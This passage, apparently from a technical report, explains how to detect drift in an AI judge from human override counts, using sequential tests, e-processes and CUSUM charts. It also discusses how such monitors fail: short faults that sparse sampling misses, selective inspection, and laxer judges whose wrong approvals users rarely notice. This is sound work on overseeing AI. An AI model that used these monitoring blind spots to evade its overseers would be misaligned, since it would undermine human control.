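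Pooling all the data so far and retesting the total every week doesn't solve the problem either. The chance of a false alarm grows more slowly, because successive totals share most of their data, but it still approaches 100% if the testing never ends. Statisticians have warned about this since the 1940s, according to Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, and one of them, Francis Anscombe, called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". Even so, in a survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. Psychologists can avoid the problem by fixing the sample size in advance, but a supervisor can't, because nobody knows when the judge will change.

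Drift-detection software often has the same fault. In *When Your Model Stops Working*, Farran (2026) ran all seven detectors from the open-source library river on simulated data, at their default settings. Four raised a false alarm within 2,500 cases in more than 90% of runs. On a language-model judge, one rolling test had a false-alarm rate of 75%.

### Wald's test, one verdict at a time

The classic solution comes from Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. His sequential probability ratio test compares two exact hypotheses and updates the comparison after every observation. Here the hypotheses are that people override 1% of inspected verdicts, as before, or 2%. For each inspected verdict, the supervisor works out how much more probable the outcome is at 2% than at 1%:

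- For an override, the ratio is 0.02/0.01 = 2, and its natural logarithm is +0.693.
- For a verdict left standing, the ratio is 0.98/0.99 ≈ 0.990, and its logarithm is about −0.010.

The product of these ratios is the likelihood ratio for the whole record. Adding the logarithms is equivalent and easier. After $n$ inspections and $k$ overrides, the log evidence for a rise is

$$L = 0.693\,k - 0.01015\,(n-k).$$

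One override raises the evidence by more than 68 inspected verdicts lower it when people leave them unchanged. On average, the evidence therefore grows if people override more than about 1.44% of the verdicts they inspect, and shrinks if they override fewer.

The table follows a week of 200 inspections with four overrides, the average number after the judge's error rate doubles.

| Next event | Change in log evidence | Log evidence so far | Likelihood ratio |
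|---|---|---|---|
| 40 verdicts stand | −0.406 | −0.406 | 0.67 |
| Override | +0.693 | 0.287 | 1.33 |
| 25 verdicts stand | −0.254 | 0.033 | 1.03 |
| Override | +0.693 | 0.726 | 2.07 |
| 60 verdicts stand | −0.609 | 0.117 | 1.12 |
| Override | +0.693 | 0.810 | 2.25 |
| 15 verdicts stand | −0.152 | 0.658 | 1.93 |
| Override | +0.693 | 1.351 | 3.86 |
| 56 verdicts stand | −0.569 | 0.783 | 2.19 |

At the end of the week, the record is 2.19 times as probable at the higher rate as at the lower one. That is weak evidence, but four such weeks together would give a ratio of about 23. A typical week at the old rate, with two overrides, multiplies the ratio by 0.54.

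Wald's test has two stopping boundaries. If the log evidence reaches the upper one, the supervisor concludes that the rate has risen, and if it reaches the lower one, that it hasn't. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, Wald's approximations put the boundaries at $\ln(0.80/0.05) = 2.77$ and $\ln(0.20/0.95) = -1.56$. The test then needs about 490 inspected verdicts on average if the rate has doubled and about 430 if it hasn't, while a one-sided test with a fixed sample needs about 790 in both cases. No test with the same error probabilities has a smaller average sample size, a result that *Optimal sequential tests yield log-optimal e-processes* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) credits to Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz.

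The lower boundary makes sense for a factory that has to accept or reject a batch of goods, but a supervisor has to keep watching because a judge that hasn't changed yet may still change later. Without the lower boundary, the test can run indefinitely, so it needs a guarantee that covers an unlimited number of checks.

### A bet against no change

That guarantee comes from the mathematics of gambling. Imagine a bettor who has one dollar and suspects the judge has got worse. A bookmaker believes the override rate is still 1% and offers fair odds for that rate. A dollar bet on "override" returns 100 dollars if people override the next inspected verdict, and a dollar bet on "stands" returns about 1.01 dollars if they don't.

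Before each inspection, the bettor puts a share $\lambda$ of all the money on "override" and the rest on "stands". An override multiplies the bettor's wealth by $\lambda/0.01$, and a verdict left standing multiplies it by $(1-\lambda)/0.99$. If the bookmaker is right about the 1%, the average multiplier is

$$0.01 \times \frac{\lambda}{0.01} + 0.99 \times \frac{1-\lambda}{0.99} = 1,$$

whatever the value of $\lambda$. The bettor can't expect to make money, so a large fortune is evidence that the bookmaker's rate is wrong.

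The bettor's wealth is a simple example of an e-process, a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis. An e-process is never negative, and if the hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 no matter when the observer decides to stop. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, describe the name as roughly five years old, although the underlying mathematics goes back most of a century.

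The main result about e-processes is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. If $M_t$ is the bettor's wealth after $t$ inspections and the hypothesis of no change is true, then

$$P\left(\sup_t M_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\right) \le \alpha.$$

$\sup_t M_t$ is the highest value the wealth ever reaches. For $\alpha = 5\%$ the threshold is 20, so a supervisor who raises the alarm when the bettor has 20 dollars has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. This is because a bettor who plans to quit on reaching 20 dollars finishes with at most one dollar on average, and if the plan succeeded more than one time in 20, the average would exceed one dollar. The 5% limit holds even if the supervisor checks every hour, skips a month or continues for ten years.

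Every $\lambda$ gives a valid test, but some make money faster when the judge really has got worse. Because winnings compound, the quantity to maximise is the average logarithm of the multiplier. At a true override rate of 2%, this is

$$0.02\,\ln\frac{\lambda}{0.01} + 0.98\,\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{0.99}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $0.02/\lambda = 0.98/(1-\lambda)$, so $\lambda = 0.02$. The multipliers are then 2 and 0.98/0.99, the same ratios as in Wald's test. As Ramdas and colleagues explain, the likelihood ratio is the best bet whenever both hypotheses are exact. A bettor who maximised average wealth instead of its logarithm would stake everything on "override" every time and go bankrupt at the first verdict that wasn't overridden.

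### How long the bet takes to pay off

With $\lambda = 0.02$ and a true rate of 2%, the log evidence grows by an average of 0.00391 per inspected verdict. The threshold of 20 corresponds to a log evidence of 2.996, so the average detection time is roughly

$$\frac{\ln 20}{0.00391} \approx 765 \text{ inspected verdicts},$$

or nearly four weeks. Ram and Ramdas treat the general case, in which the best possible detection time approaches $\ln(1/\alpha)$ divided by the average information per observation as $\alpha$ gets smaller.

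The figure of 765 ignores overshoot. The wealth can reach 20 only through an override, which doubles it, so it crosses the threshold at a value between 20 and 40. The average detection time is therefore between 765 and about 940 inspected verdicts, which is still under five weeks. Overshoot also makes the false-alarm probability slightly lower than the 5% bound from Ville's inequality, though still above 2.5%.

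By the same calculation, the random audit needs about 380 labels to detect a rise in the share of errors from 2% to 4%. Collecting them at 50 a month takes about seven and a half months. Under the running example's generous assumptions, two overrides a week reveal drift much sooner than the audit.

The four weeks apply only if the judge has already got worse when the betting starts. While the override rate stays at its old level, the bettor steadily loses money and has about a ten-millionth of a dollar left after six months. If the judge gets worse at that point, the bettor needs another 21 weeks just to get back to one dollar. CUSUM, a running sum of evidence that restarts at zero whenever it would turn negative, avoids this delay but lacks the lifetime guarantee.

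The size of the change matters even more. If the override rate rises to 3%, the bet designed for 2% reaches the threshold after about 270 inspected verdicts. If it rises only to 1.5%, just above the break-even rate of 1.44%, the bet takes about 7,500 verdicts, or 38 weeks. A bettor who doesn't know how far the rate will rise can hedge by putting a third of the opening dollar on each of three rates, say 1.5%, 2% and 4%, and letting the three accounts run separately. Their total is still an e-process. With the hedge, detecting a rise to 1.5% takes at most about 3,700 verdicts. Detecting a rise to 2% takes longer than it would without the hedge, but no more than about 1,050 verdicts.

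None of these bets can detect a fall in the override rate, which might happen if reviewers get tired. A separate bet that the rate has halved needs about 1,900 inspected verdicts, or nearly ten weeks, to detect the drop.

### An uncertain baseline

So far the supervisor has known that the old override rate was exactly 1%. A real team would have to estimate it, for example from 20 overrides in 2,000 inspections over ten weeks. The 95% confidence interval for a count of 20 runs from about 12 to 31, so the true rate could be higher or lower by a factor of about 1.5.

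If the override rate has always been 1.5%, the evidence of drift grows on average even though nothing has changed. A false alarm is then certain eventually, and takes about nine months on average. Even a steady rate of 1.2% raises the chance of a false alarm to as much as 21%. Ville's inequality still holds, but it limits false alarms only when the hypothesis being tested is true, and here that hypothesis was false from the start.

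The remedy is to test a range of rates instead of a single one. Here the null hypothesis would be that the override rate is 1.5% or less, which statisticians call a composite null hypothesis. The bet must be fair, or worse than fair, at every rate in the range. Ramdas and colleagues show that in problems of this type it is enough to use the odds for the top of the range, because the bettor does worse if the true rate is lower.

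Because of this caution, a bet on 2% against 1.5% needs about 3,900 inspected verdicts, or nearly 20 weeks, to detect a rise in the override rate from 1% to 2%. That is five times as long as with a known baseline, and there is still a small chance that the true baseline was above 1.5%. A longer baseline period would reduce the uncertainty, but only slowly. A hundred overrides would narrow it to a factor of about 1.2, but collecting them would take almost a year, during which the judge would have to stay the same.

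### Clusters of overrides

The bookmaker's odds also assume that the chance of an override is 1% whatever happened in the previous case. Real overrides are likely to cluster. A reviewer might open a run of similar refund conversations in which the judge has misread the same policy clause, and override five verdicts in a row. That would multiply the bettor's wealth by 32, so a single incident can set off the alarm.

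*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026), a study of models that predict early mortgage repayment, simulated random shocks that hit every loan at once. A monitor of how many borrowers repaid early raised an alarm in 64% to 100% of runs, depending on the settings, while a monitor of which borrowers repaid early raised one in only about 5% to 7%. An override count is vulnerable in the same way as the first monitor, because anything that affects many cases together makes it jump.

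A team can reduce the problem by betting on groups of cases. For example, it could divide the inspected verdicts into batches of ten and record only whether each batch contains at least one override. The chance of this is 9.6% at the old rate and 18.3% at the new one. If the overrides do not cluster at all, grouping delays detection only slightly, from about 765 verdicts to about 840, or 84 batches. Using one batch of 40 verdicts per working day would raise the figure to about 1,140 verdicts.

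The team has to define the batches before it sees where the overrides fall, and an incident that spreads over several batches will still count several times. Batches should therefore be about as long as a typical incident. Batching also doesn't correct for differences between reviewers. If a strict reviewer returns from leave, the override rate will rise even though the judge hasn't changed. Giving each reviewer a separate baseline solves this in principle, but 20 overrides split among five reviewers leave only four each, too few to estimate a baseline.

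### Logs without inspections

Many systems record when somebody changes a verdict but not when somebody inspects one and leaves it unchanged. Without the number of inspections, the supervisor can't count the unchanged verdicts as evidence against a rise in the override rate. Suppose people override four verdicts in a week. If they inspected 200, the evidence of a rise more than doubles. If they inspected 400, four overrides are what the old rate predicts, and the evidence falls to 29% of its previous value.

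The remedy is to log every inspection, starting before the change, because past inspections can't be reconstructed. A team without such a log can still apply the test to overrides per week, but an increase in inspections alone may then trigger an alarm.

### Three monitors with a lifetime guarantee

Several monitors from 2025 and 2026 use e-processes to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The three described here all need the correct answer for every case they monitor. Overrides can't provide this, because a verdict that nobody overrode may still be wrong. But a team could run these monitors on its audit labels.

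Farran's PITMonitor monitors models that predict a probability for each possible outcome. Once the true outcome is known, the software records where it fell in the predicted distribution, for example at the 90th percentile, and ranks that position among all the earlier ones. If the relation between predictions and outcomes is stable, every rank is equally likely. The software uses the pattern of past ranks to bet against the ranks being equally likely, and spreads its initial stake over all possible dates of change. It needs no baseline period, so it would avoid one of the main difficulties with overrides.

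Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 simulated streams in which the change came after 2,500 cases. It raised a false alarm in 3.8% of streams and detected the change in all the others. The average delay was 77 cases for an abrupt change and 1,919 for one that started in a small part of the data and spread. ADWIN, an older detector with no lifetime guarantee, had average delays of 27 and 115 cases and raised fewer false alarms (0.9%). That suggests the guarantee makes detection much slower, although ADWIN's false-alarm rate would rise on longer streams. PITMonitor also takes longer to detect a change that follows a long stable period, and it raises an alarm when a model improves as well as when it gets worse.

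*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitoring method designed to ignore harmless changes. For example, a hospital model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, might start to be used on younger patients, whose risk is easier to predict. That change should not raise an alarm, but the arrival of a new microbe that is especially dangerous to children should. The method measures how unusual the model's error on each new case is compared with its errors on a set of labelled calibration cases. A second monitor uses only the inputs and needs no labels. When it detects that the mix of cases has changed, the method gives more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones. An alarm after that means either that the correct answers have changed for similar inputs, or that the mix has moved too far for reweighting to work.

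The false-alarm guarantee holds only if the weights are right, and the software has to estimate them. On three real datasets with artificially introduced changes, and with the chance of ever raising a false alarm limited to 1%, WATCH took between 116 and 190 labelled cases on average to detect the change, while an earlier sequential test took between 537 and 803. At 50 audit labels a month, WATCH's delays would be two to four months, though those changes may have been much easier to detect than a small error rate that doubles. The first four versions of the paper left out an assumption required by one of its theorems. Prinster and colleagues found the omission with the help of the AI model Claude Opus 5 and corrected the theorem. The correction does not affect their experiments.

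Xu's loan monitor handles a problem similar to an unlogged rise in inspections. When interest rates fall, many borrowers refinance at once, so early repayments rise even if the model still ranks borrowers correctly. Xu therefore takes the number of early repayments each month as given and tests only whether the borrowers who repaid early were the ones with high scores. As long as the link between scores and repayment stays above a minimum strength, the evidence has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. To set that minimum cautiously, Xu took the lower end of a confidence interval from a three-year baseline and subtracted a tolerance, which is the same remedy as the composite null for overrides.

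The monitor needs the monthly outcome of every loan it follows (20,000 in the main analysis), and it is still slow. In simulations with 4,000 loans a month, a version that keeps restarting took a median of 45 months to detect a large weakening of the link. A CUSUM of the scores took 16 months, but it raised an alarm in 81% of runs where only the overall repayment level had changed. On real mortgages from 2016 to 2025, the test with the lifetime guarantee never raised an alarm, even for a model that nobody had updated since 2015. A rule with a weaker guarantee signalled a decline in that model in April 2018.

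A similar test for overrides would take the number of overrides each week as given and check whether people still mostly override the verdicts about which the judge was least confident. It would have the advantage of not raising an alarm if reviewers became stricter about everything. But it would also miss a decline in the judge that raised the odds of an override equally for every verdict.

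## How quickly a change can be found

The bet in the previous section tests whether the override rate has been above its baseline since the betting began. But a supervisor who has watched a steady judge for a year wants to know whether the rate has risen recently. Statisticians call this problem change detection. The changepoint is the moment when the process producing the data changes.

### The cost of a quiet year

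As the previous section showed, the bettor loses money during a quiet period and has to win it back once the judge gets worse. Each quiet week adds about 0.8 weeks to the detection delay, so after a quiet year the bettor needs about 45 weeks to reach 20 dollars.

The bettor can limit the damage by holding money back for later starting dates. Suppose the dollar is split equally among 104 accounts, one for each week of the next two years. The account that opens when the judge gets worse has to grow 2,080-fold to reach 20 dollars, which takes about ten weeks. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is still at most 5%. But to continue indefinitely, the bettor must put less and less into the later accounts. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) notes that the delay then typically grows with the logarithm of the length of the quiet period.

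### CUSUM, week by week

CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, gives up the lifetime guarantee in return for a delay that doesn't grow. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, explain the idea. Before the change the running log evidence drifts downwards, and afterwards it climbs, so the useful quantity is how far it has risen above its lowest point so far. A simple recursion keeps track of this:

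$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + \ell_t), \qquad W_0 = 0.$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the log evidence from week $t$ alone. With 200 inspected verdicts and $X_t$ overrides, it equals $0.703\,X_t - 2.03$. Dividing by 0.703 gives $X_t - 2.89$, and rounding 2.89 to 3 gives a version that a supervisor can keep on paper:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + X_t - 3).$$

Each Monday the supervisor adds last week's overrides to a running total, subtracts three, and writes zero if the result is negative. If the number of inspections varies, the supervisor instead subtracts 1.5 for every 100 verdicts inspected. The table shows the rule applied to twelve weeks of invented counts, with an alarm at five and a judge whose error rate doubles at the start of week 8.

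| Week | Overrides | Running sum without restarts | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | −6 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | −7 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | −6 | 1 |
| 9 | 5 | −4 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 | −5 | 2 |
| 11 | 5 | −3 | 4 |
| 12 | 4 | −2 | 5 (alarm) |

CUSUM raises the alarm after five weeks at the new rate, while the sum without restarts is still below zero. In betting terms, a bettor who started in week 1 has 64 cents at the end of week 12, and one who started in week 8 has 50 dollars. CUSUM uses the starting week that looks best in hindsight, so 20 dollars is no longer a safe threshold and the false-alarm rate needs a separate calculation.

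### Average run length and detection delay

Any CUSUM will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. The usual measure of its reliability is the average run length, which is the average time until an alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the average time from a change to the alarm. Raising the alarm level lengthens both the average run length and the detection delay.

Because the paper version takes only whole values, both quantities can be calculated exactly. Let $E_i$ be the expected number of weeks until an alarm when the sum stands at $i$, and let $h$ be the alarm level. Then

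$$E_i = 1 + \sum_{j<h} P(i \to j)\,E_j,$$

where $P(i \to j)$ is the probability that the sum moves from $i$ to $j$ in one week. This gives one equation for each value below the alarm level. Solving them with the old override rate gives the average run length, and solving them with the new rate gives the delay.

| Rule for overrides | Average run length | Average delay after the error rate doubles |
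|---|---|---|
| Alarm at 6 overrides in one week | 62 weeks | 4.7 weeks |
| Alarm at 7 overrides in one week | 233 weeks | 9.2 weeks |
| CUSUM, alarm at 4 | 88 weeks | 4.2 weeks |
| CUSUM, alarm at 5 | 197 weeks | 5.2 weeks |

Shewhart charts, the rules that use each week's data separately, find a change almost as quickly as CUSUM if the supervisor tolerates a false alarm every year or so. They are much slower than CUSUM if false alarms must be rarer.

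No whole-number alarm level gives an average of exactly one false alarm in two years. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) describes this as a general difficulty with yes-or-no data and uses the shortest average run length above the target. Here that means setting the alarm level at five, which gives one false alarm in nearly four years on average. The time between false alarms varies widely, so the chance of one in any given year is still about 23%.

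The delays in the table assume that the sum is zero when the judge gets worse. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that this is the worst case for CUSUM, but this assumption makes little difference here. After a long quiet period, the sum is zero about four-fifths of the time, and averaging over its usual values reduces the calculated delay from 5.2 weeks to 5.0.

An error in the baseline matters much more. If people have always overridden 1.5% of inspected verdicts rather than the assumed 1%, a CUSUM with an alarm threshold of five raises a false alarm about every 15 weeks. The previous section's baseline of 20 overrides in ten weeks can't rule out a rate of 1.5%.

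### Lorden's bound, and what the audit can do

Is there a faster method than CUSUM? Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that there is a limit. If $\gamma$ is the average run length and $I$ is the average information per unit of time after the change, then for large $\gamma$

$$\text{worst-case average delay} \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\ln \gamma}{I}.$$

CUSUM reaches this limit as $\gamma$ grows. George Moustakides later proved that when the rates before and after the change are known, no method with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay, for any $\gamma$.

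The unit of information is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. One nat of evidence multiplies the likelihood ratio by $e$, or about 2.72. In the running example, each inspected verdict carries 0.0039 nats on average after the change, so 200 of them carry about 0.78 nats a week. An audit label carries about twice as much as an inspected verdict, because the auditor finds every error, but 50 labels a month add up to only 0.09 nats a week. For one false alarm in two years, or 104 weeks, the formula gives

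$$\frac{\ln 104}{0.78} \approx 6 \text{ weeks for overrides}, \qquad \frac{\ln 104}{0.09} \approx 51 \text{ weeks for the audit}.$$

These figures are too pessimistic, especially for the audit. The bound is asymptotic, so it is accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare. The formula's result also depends on the unit of time. Measuring the average run length in inspected verdicts raises the figure from six weeks to almost thirteen.

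Exact calculation gives a delay of four to five weeks for overrides, as in the table. For the audit, suppose the team keeps a running total of each month's errors minus 1.5, resets it to zero whenever it falls below zero, and raises an alarm when it reaches two. The average time to a false alarm is then 23 months, and the average delay in detecting a change is four months, not a year. Overrides are about four times as fast as the audit, whereas the formula suggests a factor of more than eight. Allowing one false alarm every twenty years instead of every two widens the gap, adding about three weeks to the delay with overrides and about five months with the audit.

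The comparison assumes that people pick verdicts at random and that their catch rate stays at 50%. If the catch rate were a steady 13.6%, as it was for Anthropic's paid testers, detecting the change from overrides would take about eleven weeks. Below roughly 6%, the audit would be faster. A changing catch rate is a bigger problem than a low but steady one. If it slips from 50% to 40% just as the error rate doubles, people make 3.2 overrides a week instead of the four they would make at 50%, and the delay roughly doubles. If it falls to 25%, the number of overrides stays the same and can't be used to detect the doubled error rate.

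### Relatives of CUSUM

CUSUM keeps the evidence for the best starting date, whereas the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the evidence for all of them. Imagine that a new bettor arrives every Monday with one dollar and bets that the rate has just risen. If $L_t$ is the factor by which week $t$ multiplies everyone's money, their total wealth is

$$R_t = (1 + R_{t-1})\,L_t, \qquad R_0 = 0.$$

While nothing has changed, the bets are fair, so the bettors' total is on average what they brought in, one dollar per week. If the supervisor raises the alarm when the total reaches 104 dollars, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 104 weeks. On the counts in the table, the total is 1.4 dollars after week 7, 71 after week 11 and 158 after week 12, so the alarm comes in week 12, the same week as CUSUM's. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that Shiryaev–Roberts is the best method for a change in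 the distant future, while CUSUM is best for the worst case. The choice between them matters little for overrides.

The argument about fair bets still works if the bets are worse than fair. Shin and colleagues use this to build e-detectors, which add up e-processes that start at successive times. An e-detector doesn't need an exact baseline, only a ceiling, such as 1.5%, that the chance of an override never exceeds, given everything that has happened so far. The chance can vary freely below that ceiling. An alarm threshold of 104 then guarantees an average run length of at least 104 weeks.

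Shin and colleagues demonstrate the method on eight seasons of basketball results for the Cleveland Cavaliers, whose form varied too much for a fixed baseline. They set the ceiling at a 49% chance of winning and the average run length at 1,000 games or more. The detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team. In a second analysis, based on points margins, the Shiryaev–Roberts version raised the alarm in March 2015 and the CUSUM version only in February 2016. Both used the same threshold, which is stricter than CUSUM needs. They recommend Shiryaev–Roberts when no better threshold can be calculated.

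An e-detector's guarantee still fails when overrides are clustered, because within a cluster the chance of another override is far above 1.5%. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends e-detectors to cases where the distributions before and after the change are both unknown and belong to the same class.

The Page–Hinkley test, which is common in drift-detection software, is a CUSUM whose baseline is the average of all the data so far, plus a small tolerance. This is convenient for a team without a baseline period. But if the judge gets worse slowly, the average override rate rises too, which hides part of the decline.

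When events are rare, a team can also chart the gaps between them. *Synthetic-Type Control Charts for Time-Between-Events Monitoring* explains that traditional charts have meaningless control limits and give more false alarms when defects are very rare. A chart of gaps doesn't restart at the end of each month, so it may detect a change sooner, as *The problem with dichotomizing quality improvement measures* argues for anaesthesia records.

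A single gap between overrides is weak evidence of a change. The average gap is 100 inspected verdicts at the old rate and 50 at the new one. Two overrides in a row, the shortest possible gap, happen by chance about once a year, so even an alarm reserved for that event would be false too often. The monitor therefore has to accumulate evidence over several gaps. In *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025), a CUSUM of escalator fault and repair times passed even a strict threshold by the 16th observation, while a Shewhart chart of the same data never raised an alarm, even with a lenient threshold.

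### Small, slow, local and downward changes

These delays all assume that the error rate suddenly doubles. If it rises only from 2% to 3%, the CUSUM with an alarm at five takes about 15 weeks. Most charts require the user to guess the size of the change in advance, and Gomon, Putter and colleagues (2022) warn in *CGR-CUSUM* that a wrong guess can cause false alarms. Here the wrong guess adds only about two weeks to the delay. A CUSUM designed for a rise to 3% would still take about 13 weeks, because such a small change is hard to detect.

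A gradual decline takes longer to detect than a sudden one. Suppose the error rate climbs steadily from 2% to 4% over a year. For the first six months the team expects fewer than three overrides a week, so CUSUM tends to fall back to zero. The alarm typically comes around the middle of the year, when the error rate is about 3%. A team that re-estimates its baseline every quarter may never get an alarm, because each new baseline includes the latest part of the decline.

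Brief faults often go undetected. If a bad update doubles the judge's error rate for two weeks before someone reverses it, the chance of an alarm in that time is only about 20%, even though the judge makes 400 extra errors.

Changes confined to one kind of case are even harder to detect. Suppose refund disputes make up 5% of verdicts and the error rate doubles only for them. Total overrides rise from 2.0 to 2.1 a week, too small a rise to notice. A separate CUSUM for refund disputes accumulates evidence at a twentieth of the speed. If the team runs twenty such charts and wants no more false alarms in total than before, each chart is equivalent to the original slowed down by a factor of twenty, and the delay is about two years. But if every verdict on a refund dispute were wrong, people would make about seven overrides a week in total, and the ordinary CUSUM would raise an alarm within about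 two weeks.

A fall in overrides needs its own chart. Hospitals that monitor surgeons often keep two sums, one for worse outcomes and one for better, as *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart for visualisation* describes. A downward CUSUM set to allow one false alarm in two years takes about nine weeks to detect that overrides have halved. Detecting a doubling takes about half as long, because overrides are so rare that a week with one or none is never very surprising. Running both charts means accepting false alarms from both.

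### Inspecting less when nothing seems wrong

Reviewers' time is limited, so it makes sense to use more of it when evidence of drift starts to rise. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) describes a procedure for this called DE-CuSum. It follows ordinary CUSUM until the sum drops below zero. The monitor then skips observations while the sum rises back to zero by a fixed amount per step, so stronger evidence against a change leads to a longer pause. As false alarms become rarer, its detection delay stays within a constant of ordinary CUSUM's.

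That constant can be large in practice. In simulations of a modest shift in an average, using half the observations added little delay, while using a quarter added about six time steps. The theory and simulations both assume that the size of the shift is known. Hou, Bidkhori and Banerjee (2024) drop that assumption in *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Sampling Control* by designing the procedure for the least favourable change, which for overrides would be the smallest rise worth detecting.

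DE-CuSum also did considerably better than skipping observations at random, which is closer to what the team in the running example does. The team could instead inspect 150 verdicts in weeks that begin with the sum at zero and 350 in other weeks, for about the same total effort. Letting past overrides determine the number of verdicts inspected doesn't bias the test as long as the team still picks the individual verdicts at random.

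A monitor that samples too rarely will miss a fault however it schedules its samples. In *Sampling Constrained Asynchronous Communication*, Chandar and Tchamkerten (2015) study a radio receiver that sleeps most of the time and has to catch a message sent at an unknown moment. They prove that if the sampling rate multiplied by the permitted delay shrinks towards zero, the receiver almost certainly misses the whole message. This holds even if the receiver uses what it has already heard to decide when to listen, because there is nothing to react to until the message begins.

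For a judge, the corresponding product is the inspection rate times the number of verdicts issued during the fault. In the running example, the judge works around the clock and issues about 60 verdicts an hour, of which people inspect 1.2 on average. Even if every verdict were wrong for an hour, there would be a 55% chance that nobody overrode any. To catch faults this short, the team would need another alarm, such as an automatic check on the share of cases the judge approves.

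### Dating a change after the event

Finding a change in a complete record is easier than detecting it as it happens. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate with a Minimally Interruptive Clinical Decision* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) analysed 2.7 million medication alerts shown to 993 doctors at a Seoul hospital between July 2016 and December 2017. The alerts appeared as text beside the prescription, and an alert counted as overridden if the doctor carried on without changing the order. Doctors overrode 61.9% of the alerts.

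The researchers used piecewise regression, which fits a trend with one or more bends and searches for the dates where they fit best. They found a bend at month 12, after which overrides increased across the hospital. The average doctor's override rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve.

The analysis located the bend using six months of data from after it. A supervisor at month 12 would have had none of those data, so the study doesn't show how soon anyone could have raised an alarm. The hospital's software produced about 150,000 alerts a month, enough for a CUSUM to detect a sudden five-point jump in less than a day if doctors' decisions were independent. But the increase was gradual and varied widely from doctor to doctor, so a detector that sensitive would probably have raised many alarms about ordinary fluctuations.

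Cha and colleagues had no recorded reasons for individual overrides and could not establish why overrides increased. They suggest that after a year doctors had become familiar with the system, or tired of it.

Once a live CUSUM has raised an alarm, it also gives a rough date for the change, which probably came soon after the sum was last at zero. In the twelve-week table, the sum was last at zero at the end of week 7, which is exactly right, but with so few overrides the estimate could easily be several weeks out.

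## Which cases people inspect

So far, reviewers in the running example have picked their 200 verdicts a week at random. Few teams do this, because reviewers have little time and look where they expect to find mistakes, or at whatever reaches them first. This is a sensible way to correct errors, but it makes the error rate harder to measure. The error rate in the override formula covers only inspected verdicts, so without random selection it can change differently from the judge's overall error rate. This problem is called selection bias, which arises when inspected cases differ from uninspected ones in ways that affect the estimate.

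### Four routes to a reviewer

A common design sends people the verdicts the judge was least confident about. Reviewers then find more errors per hour but rarely see the judge's confident mistakes. The judge's own confidence scores also determine how much of its work people check. If an update makes the judge more confident without making it more accurate, fewer verdicts qualify for review and overrides fall.

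Other teams inspect high-stakes cases, such as every refund above 500 euros or every deployment to production. The size of a refund may have little to do with whether the judge is right about it, so the error rate among inspected cases could be above or below the average. Because the amount is recorded, a team can correct for this kind of selection fairly easily if people also inspect some of the smaller refunds.

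Reviewers who select cases by their stakes often select by appearance too. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, observe that people typically review fluent or high-impact outputs and skip weaker or ambiguous ones. Their method compares a judge's unreviewed preferences with a small set that people have confirmed, and reverses those that look too different. But the theory behind it assumes that the confirmed preferences are a fair sample of all the correct ones, which is hard to reconcile with reviewers favouring fluent outputs.

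A verdict may also reach a reviewer because the person affected objects to it, or because it is convenient to check. Reviewers open the case at the top of the queue, a short transcript, or one in a language they read well, and the log doesn't record why they chose it. Medical studies can have the same problem. In *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) describe a prostate-cancer study in which 145 of 1,000 men met the criteria for an ultrasound and biopsy, but 54 of the 145 never had them, for unknown reasons.

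### What objections miss

Users of Claude Code can see when its classifier wrongly blocks an action but seldom notice when it wrongly allows one, so almost all their overrides correct wrong blocks.

Suppose a judge wrongly blocks 100 cases and wrongly approves another 100 each week. Users get 10% of the wrong blocks reversed, but only 0.5% of the wrong approvals. The table shows what happens if the judge becomes stricter or more lenient.

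| Per week, on average | Wrong blocks | Wrong approvals | All errors | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 100 | 100 | 200 | 10.5 |
| Stricter judge | 300 | 50 | 350 | 30.3 |
| Laxer judge | 50 | 300 | 350 | 6.5 |

Errors rise by 75% whether the judge becomes stricter or laxer, but overrides nearly triple in the first case and fall by more than a third in the second. A supervisor who watches only for a rise in overrides will miss the laxer judge, which is the more dangerous of the two if the judge's job is to stop harmful actions. A chart set to detect falling overrides would eventually raise an alarm, but overrides also fall when a judge improves or when users stop bothering to object.

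Objections are less one-sided when the people harmed by a wrong approval can see it. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes between social media platforms and their users in the EU, which the centre settles independently. In 39% of the eligible disputes it received between April 2025 and March 2026, users wanted a platform to take down content it had left up. In 16% they wanted their own content restored, and in 44% they wanted an account restored. The targets of a hateful post can see it and report it, whereas the people harmed by a shell command usually can't see it.

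### A judge that gets worse where few people look

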